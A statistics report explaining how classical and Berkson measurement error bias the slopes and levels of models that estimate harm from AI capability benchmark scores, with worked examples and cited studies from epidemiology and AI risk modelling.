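# Classical and Berkson measurement error in models that link AI capability to harm

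## Capability scores, harm models and the two kinds of error

Measurement error is the gap between a quantity that drives an outcome and the figure an analyst has for that quantity. It has two basic forms. In classical error, the recorded figure varies around the true value, as readings from a shaky scale do. In Berkson error, named after the American statistician Joseph Berkson, the true value varies around a figure set in advance, as an oven's temperature varies around the setting on its dial. The difference matters for estimates of how much more harm artificial intelligence (AI) systems could do as they become more capable, because the capability figure in such estimates is never exact.

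### From a capability figure to an amount of harm

A capability-to-harm model estimates the probability, frequency or amount of harm from a measure of what an AI system can do. AI developers have mostly managed risk more simply, by testing whether a system crosses a capability threshold and adding safeguards if it does. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, object that this practice never measures risk itself, so nobody can tell how much risk the safeguards remove. A harm model is meant to fill that gap by specifying the steps between capability and harm.

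One such model describes a cyberattack in which a criminal gang sends tailored phishing emails to a large company, gets into its systems, installs malware, and then steals data or demands a ransom. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) break the attack into six components: the number of gangs, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success at each of three successive steps, and the damage from a successful attack. Their pilot study covered only the malware step. Forecasters had estimated that a gang without AI would have a 25% chance of success at this step. Cybersecurity experts then raised the estimate to 30–35% for a gang using the language models of the time, and to 40–65% for one using a language model that had mastered Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking exercises.

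Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten gangs each make twenty attempts a year, the other steps together succeed one time in ten, and a successful attack causes $5 million of damage. If the malware step has a 25% chance of success, the model predicts five successful attacks and $25 million of damage a year. If the chance is 50%, it predicts ten successful attacks and $50 million of damage.

The fuller model that Murray and colleagues published later in 2025 covers nine scenarios, from amateur phishing to state espionage, and lets benchmark performance change the number of attackers and the damage per attack as well as the chances of success. In seven of the nine, the estimated risk was higher with the best AI systems of the time than without AI. The team advises against using its exact numbers for decisions, which seems right given how far its experts disagreed on some quantities. The model's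 structure matters more here, because every estimate of added harm depends on a capability figure.

That figure is a stand-in for a capability, which *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes as a construct, meaning a theoretical quantity that nobody can measure directly the way they can measure height. Confusing wording can make a model fail a question it has the ability to answer. The cyber models have further gaps. Cybench rates the difficulty of its exercises by how long the fastest human team needed, and Murray and colleagues expect this rating to be noisy, since a tedious exercise can take hours without being hard. They also had no suitable benchmark for social engineering (tricking people into giving access), so they used performance on hacking exercises instead.

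Four symbols keep these things apart:

- **X**, the true capability, is the ability of the AI system that actually drives the harm. In the example it is how much the system really helps a gang produce malware that works against a defended company. Nobody observes it directly.
- **W**, the recorded level, is the capability figure the analyst uses, such as a measured score, an assigned level or a threshold category.
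- **Y**, the harm outcome, is what the model predicts: the chance that an attack succeeds, the number of incidents, or the logarithm of the damage.
- **β**, the harm slope, is the change in Y for each extra unit of X.

The simplest model relating harm Y to true capability X is a straight line, Y = α + βX + ε, where α is the level of harm at X = 0 and ε collects everything else that affects the outcome, such as how well the victim defends itself. If β is 0.5 and Y is a success rate in percentage points, ten more units of true capability add five points to the success rate. The analyst can't observe X, so they fit Y against the measured score W and hope the slope is β. Whether it is depends a good deal on how W came to differ from X.

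### Two equations that look alike

Under classical error,

W = X + U,

where U averages zero and is independent of X. Think of a post office scale that wobbles. Each parcel has a definite weight before anyone puts it on the scale, and the reading comes out a little above or below it. Because the wobble has nothing to do with the parcel's weight, the variances add up: var(W) = var(X) + var(U). The readings are more spread out than the weights. If the parcels' weights have a standard deviation of 3 kg and the wobble one of 1 kg, the readings have a variance of 9 + 1 = 10 and a standard deviation of about 3.2 kg.

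Under Berkson error,

X = W + V,

where V averages zero and is independent of W. Now think of a kitchen oven. The cook turns the dial to 200 degrees, and the true temperature is 194 on one day and 207 on another. The recorded level stays at 200 throughout and the truth moves around it. The variances add up in the opposite order, var(X) = var(W) + var(V), so the true temperatures are more spread out than the settings. In the extreme case where the cook only ever uses 200 degrees, W has no variance at all and every bit of variation in X comes from V.

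*Bayesian analysis of measurement error models using INLA* (Muff, Riebler and colleagues, 2013) reanalyses a planting experiment with Berkson error. Ecologists grew 60 rainforest seedlings under three target light levels (dark, middle and light), with five shadehouses for each. The light that reached the plants differed between shadehouses, so it took fifteen values around the three targets. The paper's classical example is the Framingham heart study, where researchers wanted each man's long-term blood pressure but had readings from single clinic visits, which vary from day to day.

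The classical and Berkson models differ in their independence conditions. Their equations have the same form, since W = X + U can be rearranged as X = W − U. Under classical error, the covariance of W and U is cov(X + U, U) = var(U), which is above zero whenever there is any error. High readings therefore tend to contain upward errors. The parcel with the highest reading of the day is probably heavy, but its reading is probably also too high. Under Berkson error, the covariance of W and V is zero, so knowing that the dial is at 200 doesn't help predict whether the oven is running hot or cold. Sherlock, Boon and colleagues (2026), in *Does Timing Matter?*, describe the same contrast using conditional distributions. A classical model describes how W varies for a given X, and a Berkson model describes how X varies for a given W.

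Errors can multiply instead of adding. Rehms, Ellenbach and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing complex structures of measurement error arising in the exposure assessment*, also write classical error as W = X · U and Berkson error as X = W · V, in this report's notation. The multiplicative form is often more natural for figures that span a wide range, like the solve times in Cybench, which run from minutes to a day. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums.

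### The same contrast in AI

A benchmark score can be modelled as a measurement with classical error. The AI model already has some level of ability from training, but an evaluator who runs the benchmark might get 58% one week and 62% the next, perhaps because the model's answers involve some randomness. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory behind AI evaluations, argues that most evaluations tacitly rely on classical test theory, an early twentieth-century account of exam results. That theory, like the classical error model, assumes that an observed score is the true score plus an error that averages zero and does not depend on ability. This assumption can fail if, for example, some benchmark questions leaked into a model's training data, because the resulting error raises that model's score and does not average out.

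A question that begins "suppose a model can do tasks up to this one" sets a capability level without measuring any model, much as a cook sets an oven dial. In the pilot study, Murray and colleagues showed experts five Cybench exercises, which had taken the fastest human teams between 7 minutes and five and a half hours. For each exercise, the experts estimated the gang's chance of creating malware, assuming that "this specific task is the hardest task that the LLM can solve". Many different models would fit that description, and some would help a malware author more than others. Their true capability scatters around the stated level, which is Berkson error if the scatter averages zero.

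So the same benchmark, in the same units, can come with either error, depending on whether somebody measured the level or stipulated it.

### Where the distinction came from

Berkson, a physician and statistician at the Mayo Clinic, set out the distinction in 1950 in "Are There Two Regressions?", published in the *Journal of the American Statistical Association*. Until then, statisticians had generally assumed the classical model whenever an explanatory variable contained error. Berkson distinguished studies in which a researcher samples from an existing population and measures the variable from experiments in which the researcher sets its value in advance and observes what follows. The error behaves differently in these experiments.

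The conditions for the second situation are fairly strict. *The explanatory variables are observed without error*, a handbook page from NIST, the US standards agency, explains them with a laboratory oven that dries chemical samples at settings from 300 to 500 degrees. The true temperature may differ from the setting on every run, but the differences must be random and unrelated to the setting, and the true temperature must average 450 degrees over many runs set to 450. An oven that always runs ten degrees hot fails the last condition. A hypothetical capability level also fails it if the models that match its description are, on average, more dangerous than the analyst assumes for that level.

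Berkson's paradox, which is different from Berkson error, is a selection effect that goes back to an earlier paper, Berkson (1946), *Limitations of the application of fourfold table analysis to hospital data*. Two diseases that are unrelated in the general population can appear related among hospital patients, because either one can bring a person into hospital. Similarly, if a database included AI systems only if they were very capable or had caused a notable incident, capability and harm could look negatively related in the database even if they were unrelated among AI systems as a whole. This problem comes from how the cases were selected, so it would remain even if every capability score were perfect. The terms for the two problems overlap, because "Berkson's bias" is another name for the paradox, while Cooper, Powers and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and pitfalls in analyzing, reporting,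 and interpreting health effects*, use "Berkson bias" for the effect of Berkson error.

### What was fixed first?

In most cases, the type of error depends on whether the true capability or the recorded level was fixed first. The error is classical if the system already had its capability and the recorded level came from an attempt to measure it. The error is Berkson if the recorded level was set first, by a choice, an assumption or a rule, and the true capabilities vary around it.

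Epidemiologists use a very similar rule. In *Methods to account for uncertainties in exposure assessment*, Wu, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) call an error classical when the estimate belongs to one individual, especially if the measurement is repeatable, and Berkson when a whole group gets the same value while its members' true exposures differ. One of their examples of Berkson error is assigning everyone in a study the readings from one air-quality station. The statistics are well established, but no published work seems to apply the distinction by name to models that link AI capability to harm. The type of error in each AI design therefore has to be inferred from how the design works.

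The type of error depends much more on how a figure arose than on who supplied it, so experts can produce either type. Rehms and colleagues treat an expert's estimate of an exposure as a source of classical error, because the expert was trying to estimate the exposure's true value. A security specialist who guesses how capable an existing AI system is makes the same kind of error. A specialist who answers a question about a hypothetical system starts from a capability level that someone else has set, which can produce Berkson error.

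Some figures contain both classical and Berkson error. Rehms and colleagues study German uranium miners, whose radon exposure researchers estimated from tables listing a level for each kind of job. The level for a job was an uncertain estimate, which adds a classical error shared by all miners in that job. Each miner's exposure also differed from the job's level, which adds a Berkson error. An analyst who gives every AI model in a product family the benchmark score of one member introduces similar errors. The score mismeasures that member's ability, and the other members' abilities differ from that member's. In such cases the analyst needs to ask which kind of error each step in producing the figure adds.

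### When the error is linked to the harm

The classical and Berkson models usually also assume that the error is non-differential, meaning that once true capability X is known, the recorded level W gives no further information about the harm outcome Y. Equivalently, the distribution of W given X and Y is the same as the distribution of W given X alone.

Medicine has clear examples of the assumption failing. Sherlock and colleagues describe a study of cervical cancer and a herpes virus in which the less accurate of two laboratory tests misclassified exposure to the virus less often in women with the cancer than in women without it, so the test's error depended on the outcome. They also cite work that used total cholesterol in place of LDL cholesterol to predict heart disease. Total cholesterol still predicted the disease after the researchers accounted for LDL, so it was not just a noisy measure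 of LDL.

Both failures are plausible with AI. If evaluators retest a model more thoroughly after criminals have used it in an attack, the error in its score depends on the harm. A high published score may also attract attackers to a model, which raises the number of attempts regardless of the model's true capability. The score then predicts harm even after accounting for true capability, and classifying the error as classical or Berkson does not correct this.

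### Why the answer matters

If the error is non-differential and harm is linear in capability, two datasets with the same scatter between W and X can still give different harm slopes, depending on whether the error is classical or Berkson. Sherlock and colleagues show this with simulated data. They set the true slope at 1, drew the errors from the same distribution in each design, and fitted ordinary least-squares lines to 1,000 datasets of 50 points. The estimated slopes were consistently too low with classical error. With Berkson error they centred on 1, but varied slightly more than slopes fitted to the true values of X would have.

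In an AI risk model, a slope that is too low makes each further gain in capability look less dangerous than it is. Wide confidence intervals, the usual warning sign, are a weak signal of this problem. In the simulations, classical error made the slope wrong but widened the intervals only modestly. They widened more under Berkson error, even though the slope was right on average.

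## What each error does to a straight-line harm slope

The formula for a least-squares slope explains why the simulated slopes came out too low with classical error and right on average with Berkson error. When an analyst fits a straight line for harm Y against the recorded level W, the slope is

cov(W, Y) / var(W),

or how much W and Y vary together, divided by how much W varies. Suppose that harm follows Y = α + βX + ε, and that ε has nothing to do with true capability or with the error in the recorded level. It is then possible to work out the value that the slope approaches as the dataset grows.

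### Classical error flattens the slope

With classical error, W = X + U. Since U is unrelated to both X and ε, it drops out of the top of the fraction:

cov(W, Y) = cov(X + U, α + βX + ε) = β var(X).

It does not drop out of the bottom, because var(W) = var(X) + var(U). The fitted slope therefore approaches

β × var(X) / (var(X) + var(U)) = λβ.

The factor λ (lambda) is the reliability ratio, the share of the variance in recorded scores that comes from real differences in capability. Any error makes λ less than 1, so the slope shrinks towards zero, which statisticians call attenuation. Hausman (2001), in *Mismeasured Variables in Econometric Analysis*, uses this to explain the "iron law of econometrics", that estimated effects are usually smaller than expected.

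In an invented example, the true capabilities of a set of AI systems have a standard deviation (SD) of 10 points, and the test that measures them has an error with an SD of 5 points. The reliability ratio is 100 / (100 + 25) = 0.8. Harm is the base-10 logarithm of damage in dollars, and the true slope β is 0.05, so 20 extra points of true capability multiply the damage by ten. The analyst's fitted slope will be about 0.04. Across a range of 40 points, the fitted line rises by 1.6, a 40-fold increase in damage, when the true increase is 2.0, or 100-fold. The 20% error in the slope therefore understates the increase in damage by a factor of 2.5 over this range, and by more over a wider one.

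Collecting more data narrows the confidence intervals but does not correct the bias in the slope. In *Berkson Error*, Arslan (2026) simulated 1,000 datasets of 3,000 points each, with a true slope of 0.8 and a reliability of about 0.67. The estimates averaged 0.54, and none of the 95% confidence intervals contained the true slope.

The λβ result assumes that capability is the only explanatory variable. If the model includes another variable that is correlated with capability, some of capability's effect on harm can be wrongly attributed to that variable. Butland, Armstrong and colleagues (2013), in *Measurement error in time-series analysis*, describe earlier simulations in which a cause was measured with error and a closely correlated variable with no effect was measured exactly. Some of the cause's apparent effect shifted to the other variable. The same could happen in an AI harm model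 that used a noisy benchmark score and an exact release date. Because newer systems tend to be more capable, release date would seem to affect harm in its own right, and capability would seem to matter less than it does.

### Berkson error leaves the slope alone

With Berkson error, X = W + V, and the analyst can substitute this straight into the harm equation:

Y = α + β(W + V) + ε = α + βW + (βV + ε).

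This is a straight line in W with slope β. The final bracket contains the scatter in true capability, V, along with the other causes of harm. Because V averages zero and is independent of W, the bracket behaves like ordinary noise. The covariance formula gives the same slope, since cov(W, Y) is β var(W) and dividing by var(W) leaves β.

The analyst loses precision because the variance of harm around the line grows from var(ε) to var(ε) + β² var(V). *Lack of Signal Error (LoSE) and Implications for OLS Regression* (Nalewaik, 2008) shows this in a more general setting. "Lack of signal error" is a helpful name because the recorded level contains no false variation but lacks some of the true variation, which ends up in the residuals.

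Suppose now that the levels in the example are assigned, with an SD of 10 points, and that true capability scatters around them with an SD of 5. The slope stays at 0.05. The scatter adds 0.05² × 25 = 0.0625 to the residual variance, equivalent to extra noise with an SD of 0.25 log10 units. From this source alone, damage at a given assigned level would typically vary by a factor of about 1.8 in either direction. If all other causes of harm together have an SD of 0.5, the scatter raises the residual variance by a quarter. The assigned levels are also less spread out than the true capabilities, which makes the slope estimate less precise. Because of these two effects, the analyst needs about 56% more cases to match the precision of someone who could observe true capability. Standard software accounts for this loss automatically because it estimates the residual variance from the data. In Arslan's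 Berkson simulations, the estimates averaged 0.80, and 96% of the confidence intervals contained the true slope of 0.8.

The recorded level and true capability have a correlation of 0.89 in both the classical and the Berkson example, so an analyst cannot determine which slope to expect from the correlation alone.

### Conditions for the Berkson result

The fitted line is correct only if the scatter averages zero at every assigned level, not just over the whole dataset. Suppose that systems assigned a level ten points above the average are really twelve points above it, and that systems assigned ten points below are really twelve below. The scatter then rises with the assigned level, and the slope becomes 0.06 instead of 0.05. If every system is instead ten points more capable than its assigned level, the slope is still 0.05, but the line is too high. Someone who reads the assigned level as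 true capability will then expect about three times the actual damage at each level.

The slope can be unbiased even if the scatter is wider at some levels than at others. But unequal scatter makes the usual standard errors unreliable, and it matters more when the harm function is curved.

The error must also be non-differential, meaning that the assigned level can affect harm only through true capability. A developer's safety policy could easily break this condition. If the developer puts stronger safeguards on every system it assigns to a high level, the assignment itself reduces harm, and the fitted slope will understate the effect of capability on harm.

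Finally, the scatter must be unrelated to any other causes of harm in the model. Boe, Shaw and colleagues (2022), in *Issues in Implementing Regression Calibration Analyses*, say that Berkson error is "generally viewed as not causing bias", but they list this condition among those the view depends on. Arslan simulated a case where the condition fails. The outcome had two correlated causes, with true slopes of 0.6 and 0.4, and Arslan replaced each cause with a prediction based on its own noisy proxy. The fitted slopes were too high, averaging 0.67 and 0.53, because each proxy held information about the other cause that the separate predictions left out. When Arslan used both proxies to predict each cause, the slopes averaged 0.60 and 0.40.

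In a model of AI harm, the second cause might be the number of people who use a system. If systems that are more capable than their assigned level also attract more users, part of the harm due to capability will appear as an effect of the number of users. If higher-level systems also generally have more users, the slope on the assigned level will then be wrong too.

### When a figure contains both errors

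To find the slope when a figure contains both errors, split true capability and the recorded level into a part L that they share and a part that each has alone:

X = L + V and W = L + U.

For a family of AI models, L could be the family's average capability. V is then the difference between a particular member and that average, and U is the error in the analyst's estimate of the average. If L, U and V are unrelated to one another, cov(W, Y) is β var(L), and the slope is

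β × var(L) / (var(L) + var(U)).

V does not appear in the formula, so only the classical error, U, attenuates the slope. The slope is β when there is no U and λβ when there is no V, as before.

Equal spreads in true capability and the recorded level do not show that the scores are sound. If L has an SD of 10 and both errors have an SD of 5, true capability and the recorded level each have an SD of about 11.2, but the formula still gives a slope of 0.04.

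| | Classical error only | Berkson error only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD of true capability | 10 | 11.2 | 11.2 |
| SD of recorded level | 11.2 | 10 | 11.2 |
| Correlation between them | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| Fitted slope (true slope 0.05) | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Rise in damage across 40 points | 40-fold | 100-fold | 40-fold |

Air pollution researchers routinely deal with such mixtures. The simulation study *Quantifying the short-term effects of air pollution on health* treats the error for fine particles as 43% classical and 57% Berkson in its main analysis. Butland and colleagues simulated assigning a region's average pollution to every small area within it. Uncertainty in the average adds classical error to the Berkson error, as it does with the uranium miners' job levels. The estimated effect on deaths showed little bias when a region had five or ten monitors, but with only one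 it was 6% to 38% too small, depending on the pollutant and on whether the area was urban or rural.

Testing several members of an AI model family and averaging their scores reduces U and therefore the attenuation. The differences between members remain, but they do not bias a straight-line slope.

### When the flattened slope is the right one

A slope of 0.04 is wrong as an estimate of β, but it can be the right number for a different purpose. Under classical error, a system that scores 20 points above average has probably been lucky as well as capable. On average, such systems are only 16 points above average in true capability, because the best linear prediction of X from a score W is

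(1 − λ) × (average of X) + λW.

*A Bayesian Spatial Berkson error approach to estimate small area opioid mortality* (2023) points out that this prediction has the form of a Berkson model even though the error in the score is classical. The prediction already adjusts for random error in the score, so the remaining error is unrelated to the predicted value.

Sixteen points of true capability add 0.8 to the logarithm of damage, and the flattened line also gives 20 × 0.04 = 0.8. Both imply about six times the typical damage. Applying the true slope of 0.05 to the raw score would predict ten times the typical damage, which is too much. The uncorrected slope is therefore the better choice for predicting harm from the noisy score of one more system from the same population.

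The flattened slope is the wrong choice for predicting what a change in capability would do. If a developer raises a system's true capability by 20 points, typical damage goes up tenfold, but the flattened line predicts a sixfold increase. If the developer instead raises the score by 20 points by training on the benchmark's questions, damage may not go up at all. Most capability-to-harm models are meant to predict the effects of real changes, such as how much more dangerous the next generation of systems will be, so they need the true slope, β. Dividing the flattened slope by λ can recover β if the analyst has a good estimate of λ.

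Even for prediction, the flattened slope applies only to the population and test it was estimated from. The reliability ratio depends on how much capability varies among the systems. Among leading systems whose capabilities have an SD of only 5 points, the same test has a reliability of 0.5, and the right slope for prediction is 0.025. A given gap in scores therefore predicts a much smaller difference in harm between two leading systems than between two systems drawn from the full range.

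A shift in the average also makes the line's predictions wrong, and this is probably the more serious problem for AI. Suppose the analyst fitted the line to systems with an average capability of 50, and the next generation has an average of 80 with the same spread. At a score of 80, the old line predicts the harm expected from a true capability of 74, because a score that high was partly luck among the original systems. In the new generation, 80 is an ordinary score, and systems that get it have a true capability of 80 on average. The old line therefore predicts about half the damage they typically cause.

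Changing the test has similar effects. *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings*, a study of medical prediction models, measures them by the calibration slope, which is 1 when actual outcomes rise at the same rate as predicted ones. The slope was 1 when measurement quality stayed the same. It fell below 1 when measurements were noisier in the new setting than in the data used to build the model, and rose above 1 when they were more precise. In the AI example, moving to a better test with an error SD of 2 points would raise the right slope for prediction from 0.04 to 0.048, and an analyst who kept the old line would understate the differences in harm between systems. Evaluators have to replace benchmarks whenever AI systems get nearly everything right, so this problem will come up often in AI harm models.

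### When the harm figure is itself a prediction

The two types of error swap effects when they occur in the harm figure instead of the capability figure. Classical error in harm does not bias the slope, because noise added to harm changes neither its covariance with capability nor the variance of capability. Berkson-type error in harm attenuates the slope.

This kind of error arises when the harm figure is a best guess. Hyslop and Imbens (2000), in *Bias from Classical and Other Forms of Measurement Error*, suggest that people who know they are unsure of a quantity may report their best estimate of it. The error in a good best estimate is unrelated to the estimate but must be related to the true value. For example, victims of AI incidents often don't publish their losses, so an analyst might estimate them from each victim's size and industry. Those estimates will be too low for the worst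 incidents and too high for the mildest.

Let H be the predicted harm, so that Y = H + R, where R averages zero and is unrelated to H. Then cov(H, Y) equals var(H), and a regression of predicted harm on true harm has the slope

k = var(H) / var(Y),

which is below 1 because predictions vary less than the things they predict. If H has no link to capability except through true harm, a regression of H on X gives kβ. Suppose the analyst's loss model captures 60% of the variance in the logarithm of damage. Even with perfect capability scores, the slope drops from 0.05 to 0.03, and the 100-fold rise across 40 points looks like a 16-fold one. If the capability scores also have a reliability of 0.8, and the two errors are unrelated, the slope is 0.024 and the rise looks only nine-fold.

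Shrinkage of this size occurs in practice. In *Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data*, Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud (2025) trained models to predict the wealth of African communities from satellite images. The models explained about three-quarters of the variation in wealth, which is good by the standards of the field, and k was 0.79. A study that used these predictions to measure the effect of an aid project would find an effect about a fifth too small. Freedman's *Berkson measurement error in epidemiology* gives an example involving potassium in the diets of 50-year-old women. Predicted potassium density was 6% higher among women with postgraduate education than among those who had finished only high school, but an unbiased estimate put the difference at 22%. Freedman concludes that Berkson error can cause bias, contrary to common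 belief.

Nalewaik found signs of the same problem in US economic growth figures. Early estimates of growth draw on incomplete data and vary less than the revised ones. When Nalewaik regressed growth on stock or bond prices, the coefficients were larger with the revised estimates than with the early ones. First estimates of the damage from AI incidents may well have the same problem.

If the capability figure was an input to the harm prediction, however, Nalewaik shows that the slope is unbiased, provided that the prediction uses its inputs correctly. The standard errors are still too small, because the predicted harms lack some of the real scatter. The cyber risk model from Murray and colleagues is an example, since it uses benchmark scores among its inputs to predict expected annual losses. A regression of those losses on benchmark scores would return the relationship that experts had put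 into the model. The fit would be close, but it would not be evidence that the relationship holds in the world.

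## What each error does when harm grows exponentially, is a probability or has a threshold

Berkson error doesn't bias the slope of a straight line, because the effects of overshoots and undershoots in true capability cancel out. But if harm rises faster and faster with capability, a system ten points above its assigned level raises average harm more than a system ten points below lowers it. The average harm at that level is therefore higher than the curve's value there.

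A Taylor approximation gives the size of the effect. Let harm be f(X), with X = W + V as before. For small V,

f(W + V) ≈ f(W) + f′(W)V + ½f″(W)V²,

where f′ is the slope of the curve and f″ is its curvature. Averaging over all the systems at an assigned level W removes the middle term, because V averages zero:

expected harm at W ≈ f(W) + ½f″(W) var(V).

The extra term is zero for a straight line, positive where the curve bends upwards and negative where it bends downwards, so Berkson error smooths the curve.

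Like Berkson error, classical error blurs the curve, but it also stretches it along the score axis. Muff and colleagues derive that if true capability and the error are both normally distributed, the true capabilities behind a given score W are too. Their mean is the linear prediction given earlier, which accounts for the stretching. Their variance, var(X)(1 − λ), affects the curve just as Berkson scatter does.

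The exact results below assume normal, non-differential errors and harm that rises with capability.

### Exponential harm

Suppose expected harm is exp(α + βX), so each extra point of capability multiplies harm by the same factor. The earlier invented example, in which 20 points multiply damage by ten, has this form. Its slope is 0.05 in base-10 logarithms, which makes β 0.115 in natural logarithms.

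With Berkson error of constant variance, expected harm at an assigned level is

exp(α + βW) × exp(β² var(V) / 2).

The second factor does not contain W, so the slope is still β and only the level of the curve changes. Expected damage rises by about 18% if true capability scatters around the assigned level with a standard deviation (SD) of 5 points, and by about 94% if the SD is 10 points.

Suppose two systems have the same assigned level, but one is ten points above it and the other ten points below. The stronger one causes 3.16 times the damage of a system exactly at that level, and the weaker one 0.32 times. The average is 1.74 times, even though the two systems' average capability equals the assigned level. If true capability is normally distributed around the assigned level with an SD of 10 points, the systems above that level cause about seven-eighths of the expected damage.

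This is consistent with the earlier result for a straight line fitted to the logarithm of damage. That line correctly gives the typical damage at each level, but the average is higher because damage is skewed towards high values. A risk model that multiplies the number of attacks by the damage per attack has to use the average.

Whether the raised level is a mistake depends on how the analyst uses the curve. A curve fitted to harm at assigned levels correctly predicts average harm for other systems assigned in the same way. With an SD of 5, it is 18% too high for a system whose true capability is known to equal W. In practice, analysts seem more likely to make the opposite mistake of taking a curve that relates harm to true capability and inserting an assumed level, as if every system at that level had the same true capability. This understates expected harm by 15% with an SD of 5 and by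 48% with an SD of 10.

With classical error, expected harm given the score is also exponential, but with a slope of λβ. Take the earlier test, with a capability SD of 10 and a reliability of 0.8. The slope drops from 0.115 to 0.092, and the leftover scatter raises the whole curve by 14%. The fitted curve is therefore too high for weak systems and too low for strong ones. It crosses the true curve at

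β var(X) / 2

above the average score, or 5.8 points in this example. At 20 points below average, the fitted curve gives 1.8 times the damage that a system with that true capability would cause. At 20 points above average it gives only 0.72 times. *Effects of Classical Exposure Measurement Error on the Shape of Exposure-Disease Associations* likewise reports that under nonlinear associations classical error does not always weaken the association at a given exposure level.

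Poisson regression, the standard model for counts such as incidents per year, usually gives the expected count this exponential form. Constant Berkson scatter should then leave the slope unbiased. The results of the seedling experiment, where the outcome was the number of new leaves, are consistent with this. When Muff and colleagues allowed for the error in light levels, the slopes did not change and the intervals became slightly wider.

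Their model allowed for extra variation in the counts, which matters a good deal. A pure Poisson model assumes that the variance of a count equals its mean, m. Berkson scatter raises the variance to

m + m²(exp(β² var(V)) − 1).

If systems at a given level cause an average of ten incidents each and β is 0.115, a scatter of 5 points raises the SD of the count from 3.2 to 7.0. Intervals from a pure Poisson model would therefore be much too narrow.

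The increases of 18% and 94% also depend on the scatter being normal. In general, the multiplier is the average of exp(βV). *Adjusting for Berkson error in exposure in ordinary and conditional logistic regression* (Oraby, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) gives the result for a gamma distribution, which has a longer upper tail. For an assigned level of 50 and an SD of 10, gamma scatter multiplies expected harm by 2.2 instead of 1.94. At an SD of 21, normal scatter multiplies it by about 19, but with gamma scatter the average is infinite. Real damage has a ceiling, so the infinite average only means that the exponential curve can't continue forever. But it also shows how much an estimate of expected harm can depend on a few systems much more capable than their assigned level, and analysts know least about those systems.

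### Scatter that grows with the level

Constant scatter is a strong assumption for AI. An assumed level close to existing systems is fairly easy to interpret, while a level far beyond them could describe many different systems. If the variance of the scatter is proportional to the level, var(V) = κW, expected harm becomes

exp(α + βW + β²κW / 2).

The extra term now contains W, so it raises the slope by β²κ/2. In the running example, if κ is 2, the SD of the scatter is 7.7 points at level 30 and 11.8 at level 70, and the slope rises from 0.115 to 0.128. Expected damage then rises 170-fold between those two levels, whereas a 40-point increase in true capability would raise it 100-fold.

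*Biases in estimating the effect of cumulative exposure in log-linear models* (Steenland, Deddens and Zhao, 2000) reports an upward bias of this kind in simulations of occupational disease. The simulations had 30,000 workers in three jobs with average exposure levels of 1, 2 and 3, and assigned everyone in a job the average exposure level of a sample of 100 colleagues. Each worker's cumulative exposure was the level multiplied by the time in the job. When the SD of exposure was 70% of the average in every job and workers had spent similar times in their jobs, the estimated slope was 0.78, compared with a true slope of 0.6. When the SD was the same in all three jobs, there was little bias.

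The bias reversed when time in the job varied widely. The slope fell to 0.52 because the fitted curve overstated risk at moderate cumulative exposures and understated it at the highest. Steenland and colleagues could not explain this. A likely reason is that a worker can develop the disease only once, so a few extreme exposures can't push the probability of disease above 1, although they can raise the average of an exponential without limit.

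*Shared and unshared exposure measurement error in occupational cohort studies* describes similar flattening in simulated survival data. With constant, independent Berkson error, the exposure-response curves stayed nearly straight on the logarithmic scale. When the error grew with exposure, the estimated slope at low exposures was more than twice the slope at high exposures, and six to eight times that slope when workers also shared some of their errors. For AI, the direction of the bias may depend on how the analyst defines harm. The number of incidents a system causes can keep growing, but the probability that it ever causes a serious incident flattens out because it cannot exceed 100%.

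Multiplicative errors, a common cause of growing scatter, can bias an estimate up or down depending on whether they are classical or Berkson. Goldman, Mulholland and colleagues (2011), in *Impact of exposure measurement error in air pollution epidemiology*, added realistic amounts of multiplicative error to six years of daily carbon monoxide readings from Atlanta. They then used Poisson models to relate the altered readings to 166,950 emergency visits for heart and circulatory disease. Classical-type error reduced the estimated excess risk per unit of pollution by 18% to 92%, depending on the amount of error, while Berkson-type error increased it by 2% to 31%.

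The effect of carbon monoxide was so small that the exponential curve was almost straight over the range of the data, so curvature can't explain much of that increase. The more likely cause is that the errors averaged zero on the logarithmic scale. Suppose AI systems are assigned a task limit of eight hours, and their true limits typically differ from it by a factor of two in either direction. Half are above eight hours and half below, but their average is about ten hours, because doubling adds more hours than halving removes. If harm rises in a straight line with hours, the slope on assigned hours will be 27% too high, but if it rises in a straight line with the logarithm of hours, the slope will be unbiased. An analyst therefore has to decide which scale harm depends on before concluding that the error causes no bias.

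Goldman and colleagues also expressed the risk per interquartile range, the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles of the recorded levels. Measured this way, Berkson-type error reduced the estimated risk by 5% to 34%, because recorded levels are less spread out than true ones. The estimated difference in harm between a typical low and a typical high assigned level could therefore be too small even when the estimated harm per point is too large.

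Multiplicative classical error also changes a curve's shape, so a proportional relationship appears to have diminishing returns. If harm is proportional to true capability and the logarithm of the score has a reliability of 0.8, expected harm rises only with the 0.8 power of the score. Doubling the score then appears to increase harm by 74% instead of 100%.

### Harm as a probability

Many harm models use a probability, such as the chance that a gang succeeds at the malware step. One standard formula for it is Φ(α + βX), where Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and SD 1 is below z. The formula's graph against X is an S-shaped curve that stays between 0 and 1.

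To derive the effect of Berkson error, imagine that an attack succeeds whenever α + βX exceeds a random obstacle with mean 0 and variance 1. Substituting X = W + V adds βV to the randomness, which raises its variance to 1 + β² var(V). Rescaling to a variance of 1 gives

Φ((α + βW) / √(1 + β² var(V))).

Both α and β shrink by the same factor, so the level at which the chance is 50% stays the same. Every other probability moves towards 50%.

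Under classical error, the slope shrinks for two reasons. It becomes

λβ / √(1 + β² var(X)(1 − λ)).

Suppose capability has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, α is −2 and β is 2. With an error variance of 0.25, the slope is 1.41 under Berkson error and 1.19 under classical error. The probabilities are as follows.

| Assigned level or score | Chance if this were the true capability | Berkson error | Classical error |
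|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 8% | 7% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 38% |
| 2 | 98% | 92% | 81% |

Either error changes the chance of success most, in relative terms, at the bottom of the range, where it more than triples. An analyst who applied the true curve to an assigned level of 0 would treat systems at that level as almost harmless, because the curve leaves out the minority that are much more capable than their level. Classical error also moves the 50% point from 1 to 1.25, because it stretches distances from the average score by a factor of 1/λ.

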